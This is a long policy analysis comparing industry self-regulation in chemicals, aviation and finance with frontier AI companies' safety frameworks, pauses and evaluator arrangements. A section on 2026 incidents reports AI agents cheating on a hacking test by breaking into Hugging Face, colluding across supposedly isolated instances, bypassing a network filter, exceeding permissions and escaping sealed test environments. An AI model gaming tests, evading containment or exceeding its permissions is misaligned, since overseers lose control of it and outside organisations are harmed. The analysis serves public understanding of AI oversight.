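A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public and government distrust.

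Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of penalties, since it often restricts those that competitors can impose on each other.

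King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members. The data came from toxic emissions reports required by US law. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and type of product. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved relative to those estimates.

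Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year, or roughly a tenth of the standard deviation across companies and years. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

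They also compared the years before and after the programme began, and found that the yearly reduction in toxic emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. This difference remained significant with the stricter controls. One explanation is that members used the programme as cover, while non-members faced more outside pressure. Another is that members had already made the easiest reductions or reported their emissions more fully at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

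A later paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a larger harmful effect. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join.

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both methods suggest there was one.

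One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people who live nearby. Managers therefore have good reason to use what they learn from other members about preventing explosions. If this explanation is right, a voluntary code works better against dangers that the company already wants to avoid.

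Responsible Care also protected chemical companies' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the self-regulatory programme existed. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can serve its members by changing what people think of the industry instead of fixing the problem.

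The association later strengthened the programme and made outside certification mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. An outside auditor can identify a company that is falling behind, but somebody still has to make it improve. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

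### Airlines: what happens to safety when profits fall

It is hard to test directly whether competition lowers safety, but airline data can test a related claim, that companies under financial pressure become less safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to compare each airline's accident rate with its previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect, since an accident can reduce profits. The study also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected all airlines.

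An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 7.4% lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was marginally significant, but when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, the estimated effect was larger and more precise. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

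The link was strongest for smaller airlines. The largest airlines showed no clear effect on accidents, although the accident data were too sparse to prove that the groups differed. Rose also looked at incidents, hazardous events that do not cause serious injury or damage. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, perhaps because careful companies report more. Rose suggested that large airlines may have easier access to money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation safety, may supervise them more closely.

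A later study by Madsen, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were least safe when their profits were near their target, where a small saving could determine whether they met it, and safest when profits were far above or far below it, according to Brigham Young University. Companies may therefore cut safety to meet a profit target even if they are not in financial trouble.

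Neither result shows that competition itself makes flying more dangerous. Congress opened the airline industry to much more competition in 1978 while safety regulation remained in place, and accident risk did not rise afterwards in Rose's data. The airline evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim: financial pressure can reduce safety even in a regulated industry, but more competition does not have to if a regulator sets minimum safety standards.

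### The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that knew too little

The FAA delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, as US law allows. This gives the agency the use of expertise that it could not easily hire, but the Boeing 737 MAX showed the weakness of the arrangement.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 after its rival Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the new model without expensive simulator training. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development but did not tell the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

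Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later.

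The FAA had the power to keep the aircraft from flying, but before the crashes it lacked an independent understanding of the system it was approving. Airbus and Boeing both needed certification, but a rule that applies to every competitor can still fail if the pressure to compete affects what they tell the regulator, as it did with Boeing.

Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Only about a tenth of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Congress also gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who do certification work. An AI agency modelled on the FAA, as Anthropic has proposed, would also need staff who could tell when a test had missed something.

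### Finance: an industry body with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes binding rules for its members under government supervision. It grew out of the reforms that followed the 1929 stock market crash. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 and four years later allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under SEC supervision. FINRA was formed in 2007, when two existing self-regulators combined their work.

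Its authority works as follows:

1. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join.
2. FINRA writes rules for its members, most of which need the SEC's approval before they take effect.
3. FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules.
4. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
5. The SEC inspects FINRA, can change its rules and can withdraw its registration.

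Expulsion from FINRA is a much more serious threat than expulsion from the chemical industry's association. A chemical company could leave the association and keep selling chemicals, while a broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to do business with the public.

FINRA also funds itself with fees from its members, so it does not depend on Congress for a budget. Mark, who proposes a similar body for AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that industry funding would let the body pay market wages. That would help it hire skilled staff, which is one of the main difficulties in building a capable regulator, but relying on the industry's money could also make it reluctant to offend its largest members.

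Some critics think FINRA is too weak. Its best-known failure was missing the enormous fraud that Bernard Madoff ran while his brokerage firm belonged to FINRA and, earlier, to one of its predecessors. FINRA said it had no authority over the investment advisory business Madoff used for the fraud. The SEC did have that authority, but it also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings. Adding a second supervisor is of limited use if both overlook the same evidence.

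Others think a private body should not have so much power over its members. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. The case shows how much expulsion, FINRA's strongest penalty, depends on a public agency.

FINRA's effect on investor safety is hard to measure. Membership is compulsory, so researchers cannot compare members with similar firms outside it, as they could with Responsible Care. The number of fines is a poor substitute, because it could rise either when brokers behave worse or when FINRA catches more misconduct.

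### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI involves very few companies, which is its one clear advantage over these industries. King and Lenox explain that small groups cooperate more easily because one or two members may care enough about the result to contribute more than their share. INPO covered every US nuclear operator, while Responsible Care began with fewer than one in ten of the chemical companies in the study, although they owned about a third of the plants. AI companies could plausibly organise themselves as the nuclear utilities did, but they compete for the same customers and would have more to gain from breaking an agreement than the utilities did.

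AI accidents are likely to be harder to detect. An aircraft crash is almost impossible to hide, and investigators can usually work out its cause. Researchers could measure pollution only because the law required plants to report it, and King and Lenox doubted that they could have done their study in many other industries. An AI company can discover dangerous model behaviour internally and tell nobody. Some harms might never be traced to the company's mistake, such as those caused by criminals using a model stolen a year earlier. Nobody could therefore reliably judge whether self-regulation worked until reporting rules were in place.

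AI safety science is also less mature. INPO's inspectors could compare a plant with well-run plants elsewhere, and aviation engineers had decades of accident reports, but AI companies do not yet have an equally reliable way to tell that a model is safe. An industry body may therefore require procedures instead of results, as Responsible Care did, and a company can follow a procedure without reducing the danger. Boeing's case suggests that a public regulator would face a similar problem, since it would depend on the companies for much of its knowledge.

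Foreign rivals matter more for AI than for most of the older industries. A nuclear plant cannot move abroad and still supply the same city. A foreign airline needs permission to fly to the United States, and a foreign broker generally has to register to serve American customers. Chemical companies face foreign competition, but a government can inspect the plants on its own territory. People can download an AI model from another country or use it over the internet, so a national rule would leave some foreign competition in place.

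The industries also responded at different speeds. The utilities set up INPO within months of Three Mile Island, but the chemical industry took almost five years to respond to Bhopal with Responsible Care and didn't require outside certification until 2005. Congress authorised self-regulation by brokers nine years after the 1929 crash. If Amodei is right that serious damage could come within a year, only the nuclear industry's pace would be fast enough.

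All these arrangements also began after a serious failure. Three Mile Island frightened the utilities but released little radiation, so the industry survived and could learn from it. Bhopal killed thousands of people but did not threaten the chemical industry worldwide or the governments that regulated it. A first AI disaster might be similarly limited and lead to similar reforms. But if it were as severe as some of the companies fear, there might be no chance to improve the rules afterwards. In that case, the most useful precedent may be INPO's system for sharing near misses, because it lets companies learn from failures before one becomes a disaster.

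## What AI companies have done when acting alone

Frontier AI companies set limits on themselves before any law required them to. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy setting out the safeguards a company will apply at each level of model capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

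Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, partly because its rivals had not made the same one. Yet later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models and training runs without any law requiring it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous their abilities were, and listed safeguards for each level. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

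From its first version, the promise let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to act.

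So the promise depended on rivals' behaviour well before Anthropic dropped it. But many people believed it was binding, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic also relaxed some details of its policy, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of improvements to six, because the shorter interval left too little time for better tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users, and that a few employees able to steal a model added little to it. Other revisions broadened the policy. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

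### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

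Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *TIME* much the same reason, saying it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave more practical reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People at Anthropic generally understood the higher safety levels to require protecting a model's weights from government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that security ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either on its own.

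He also thought the promise distorted the company's judgement. The people assessing a model have a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed a threshold if finding that it has could stop the business.

Karnofsky argues that the policy was mainly supposed to push companies to build safeguards and to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and that a voluntary pause was never its main purpose. His best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have done it as well without something like the policy. He works at Anthropic, and nobody can observe what it would have done otherwise. If he is right, a company's own rules can overcome commercial pressure when they set a difficult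 but achievable target, but are much less likely to when they require a long pause.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the third because the second would have encouraged Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when that was untrue.

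They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an outcry, but admitting high risk in a report and explaining why the company is going ahead anyway will probably attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

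### What the competitor clause promises

A competitor clause makes a safety commitment depend on what rival companies do. Anthropic's has three parts, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, the July 2026 revision:

1. Anthropic is ahead. If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
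2. Competitors are careful. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will at least match their overall reduction in risk. It will delay until it can.
3. A competitor has a better safeguard. If there is strong evidence that a rival's measure is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay.

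Anthropic's promise to delay does not cover a case in which it has a highly capable model and a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. The first part of the promise does not apply because a competitor will soon have such a model, and the second does not apply because that competitor is not careful. A race to the bottom is most likely in this case, which may also be the most common, since the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart.

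Under the clause, Anthropic therefore commits to a delay mainly when it would lose little by delaying, either because it is safely ahead or because its rivals are being careful too. The second case resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do. But Anthropic needs strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful, and it may be unable to get that from companies that keep their work secret.

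The first two parts also apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, a model reaches that level if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if AI progress becomes at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic decides whether either condition has been met.

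Before version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards, which it could lower if a rival was careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if it is well ahead or its rivals do the same. For example, security against hackers working for governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the dangers that other companies' models already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Since April 2026 the policy has also included a statement that Anthropic may pause in cases the competitor clause does not cover. This statement, which Anthropic called a clarification,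 leaves the decision to the company.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar exceptions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not set conditions like OpenAI's.

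A careless company could in principle give both of them a reason to lower their standards. OpenAI's conditions at least require it to make any such change publicly, so outsiders could challenge the decision.

### Reports of rushed testing

A company can also save time by testing less, without changing its policy. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. That may be true, and shorter tests are not necessarily worse, but the report fits the claim that competition leaves less time for safety work.

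A clearer case came in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak was a way around all of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking skills. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside tests had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model may well have been safe, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that it was.

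At the time, Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, a model with similar hacking ability, from the public. OpenAI, its main rival, released its own model with safeguards and let only vetted users make the most sensitive requests. Anthropic's restraint did not lead OpenAI to hold back its model, and customers could buy a comparable product from OpenAI while Mythos was unavailable.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

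In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. From 11 to 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on the test, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings that August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

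OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for the latest models OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Six days later, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

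A wider pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and use that involved tools, until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

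OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

During security tests, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed and got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

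### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Amodei said Anthropic's later restraints did not follow a particular incident. In November, he announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if the work was not good enough by January.

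Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News. Meanwhile, Anthropic began requiring its most sensitive models to run only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and revising its training data and reinforcement learning tasks.

Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei describes it as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

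Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the minimum wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Another weakness, as Tech Trenches points out, is that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Better monitoring, for example, may help researchers both catch dangerous behaviour and build stronger agents.

### The restraints of 2026 compared

The table also includes two cases of restraint with fewer public details. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In November, Anthropic was holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

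| Company | What it held back | How long | Stated reason | Did an incident come first? | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Dangerous hacking ability | None reported | No, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Stronger controls | Yes, the Hugging Face attack | Partly, Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
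| Anthropic | External hacking evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Better alignment and security | Yes, Claude's break-ins | Partly, through OpenAI's separate pause |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not disclosed | Safety and security | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI | Most work on its most capable models | From September, with no fixed end | New safeguards needed | Yes, agents escaping restrictions | No, Google and Anthropic kept releasing models |
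| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October, with no new date reported | Model exceeded its permissions | Yes, in internal tests | No, Google and Anthropic kept releasing models |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Security and alignment | No, according to Amodei | None reported |
| Anthropic | Use of a new model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | Time for humans to study it | None reported | None reported |
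| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until misuse detection improves | Misuse | None reported | None reported |

These cases contradict the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company will ever slow down unless its rivals do. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. Nine months later, Anthropic announced a delay that Amodei called "very substantial". But the competitor clause does not appear to have required the delay, so Karnofsky may still be right about the effect of written policies.

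Incidents seem to strongly influence whether AI companies restrain themselves. All three of OpenAI's restraints followed an attack, an escape or a worrying test. An incident makes the danger harder to dismiss and gives the company practical reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and repairing its systems.

Rivals mostly kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Freedom Bunker. In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and xAI released Grok 4.6. These releases don't prove that the companies neglected safety, since they may have tested the models thoroughly. But none of them is known to have matched OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's delay.

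The companies that slowed down also kept selling new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, as Tech Trenches notes. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. As a rough illustration, a company that does a year's work in six months and then waits six weeks is still more than four months ahead of its old schedule. A six-week delay could matter a lot in the race between companies but do much less to help safety researchers catch up.

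### Why the reasons for a delay are hard to check

A delay can have several causes at once. A company may lack chips, find a flaw in its design or want to avoid bad publicity, and still truthfully describe the delay as good for safety. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was restraint unless they know what the company would have done without the safety concern.

Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches argues that some delay probably did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the delay more credible, but it doesn't show that the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

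Investors' reaction is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, according to WSOC-TV, but index funds had to buy them on the day of the announcement. Amodei had also written that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the news. Investors may have cared more about this use of Claude than about the delay.

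Companies also choose which decisions to reveal. They have a reason to publicise a delay that hurt their business and to keep quiet about a test they skipped. Some may hold models back without announcing it, for example to hide their progress from rivals. Counting announced acts of restraint therefore cannot show which company is the most careful, or how often competition led a company to take a risk.

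### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders hoped from the start to set off a race to the top. His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

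This could work even if no executive at a rival company cares about safety. If a practice costs little and helps attract scarce researchers, copying it makes business sense. The spread of safety frameworks to eleven other companies is consistent with this account. So is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, which Altman made within days of Amodei's September essay.

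But Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic's strategy works. Companies may have adopted frameworks because they expected regulation or faced the same public pressure. thezvi adds that applicants may mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

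Companies also have less incentive to adopt a safety practice as it becomes more expensive. A company can publish a framework without delaying anything, but withholding a finished model costs sales, and no rival is known to have copied Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Companies can also copy weaker commitments. Google DeepMind and OpenAI included competitor clauses in their 2025 frameworks after Anthropic widened its exception, although that does not prove they were following its example.

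A more basic objection is that the race to the top cannot make every developer adopt adequate practices. It depends on rewards from recruits, customers and the public, so a company that can find enough staff and buyers without those practices has little reason to adopt them. If four companies adopt a safeguard against biological weapons and the fifth does not, criminals can use the fifth company's model. Amodei himself considers commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real", and he does not think self-regulation is a complete solution.

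The strategy also has a drawback. Amodei writes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as a race for better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the race for more powerful AI, because he considers even Anthropic's own practices far from adequate. The strategy lowers overall risk only if its effect on safety outweighs its effect on the speed of development, and nobody has measured either.

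### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. They could check some of the claims that the public has to take on trust, such as why a training run started late.

Anthropic's first choice for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two were already commercial partners and had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide reports.

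Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluation, although it acknowledged that shared or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

METR's arrangement is stronger. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. People outside Anthropic and METR will learn from this access only if METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will.

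Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it might later expand SecureBio's access. Before these agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. The fear is understandable, since details of how a company trains a model can be essential for evaluators to judge the risk, and the same details could be valuable to competitors.

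OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code and training data, but their access depends on what each assessment needs. Apollo is to have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

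Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

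thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, at least with METR, although thezvi thinks neither company has fully delivered. Even an evaluator with full access could only report a danger, because the companies still decide whether to train and release their models.

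## What AI companies have done together, and what antitrust law permits

Joint self-regulation could spare a careful company the disadvantage of acting alone. By December 2026, AI companies had made several joint promises and were preparing their own standards body. But the promises set no penalty for breaking them, and US antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to create such a penalty.

### What the companies have agreed

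| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Every major frontier lab except xAI | Share safety research and information about threats | No public authority | None in law |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks exceed the company's own limits | No official body | None |
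| White House Accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, a monitoring team, an outside audit and a board review | The company's own board and an auditor it hires | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing it | Follow standards for testing and incident reports | Certified outside auditors | Not disclosed |

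Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety research and standards. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that by April 2026 xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. Members can use the Forum to warn each other about a new jailbreak, but no law requires labs to join and no public agency supervises the Forum.

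OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025 and tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

The Seoul commitments cover more companies. Sixteen signed them at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below limits the company had set itself.

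Compliance has been uneven. Williams and Freund count 12 companies that have published a safety framework, compared with 20 that signed the commitments. xAI met the deadline with a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

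Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a framework, but the promise to stop is much harder to check, since a company that reaches its own limit can raise that limit. Anthropic's competitor clause is also hard to reconcile with the promise, because it lets Anthropic continue when a careless rival is close behind.

### The White House Accord

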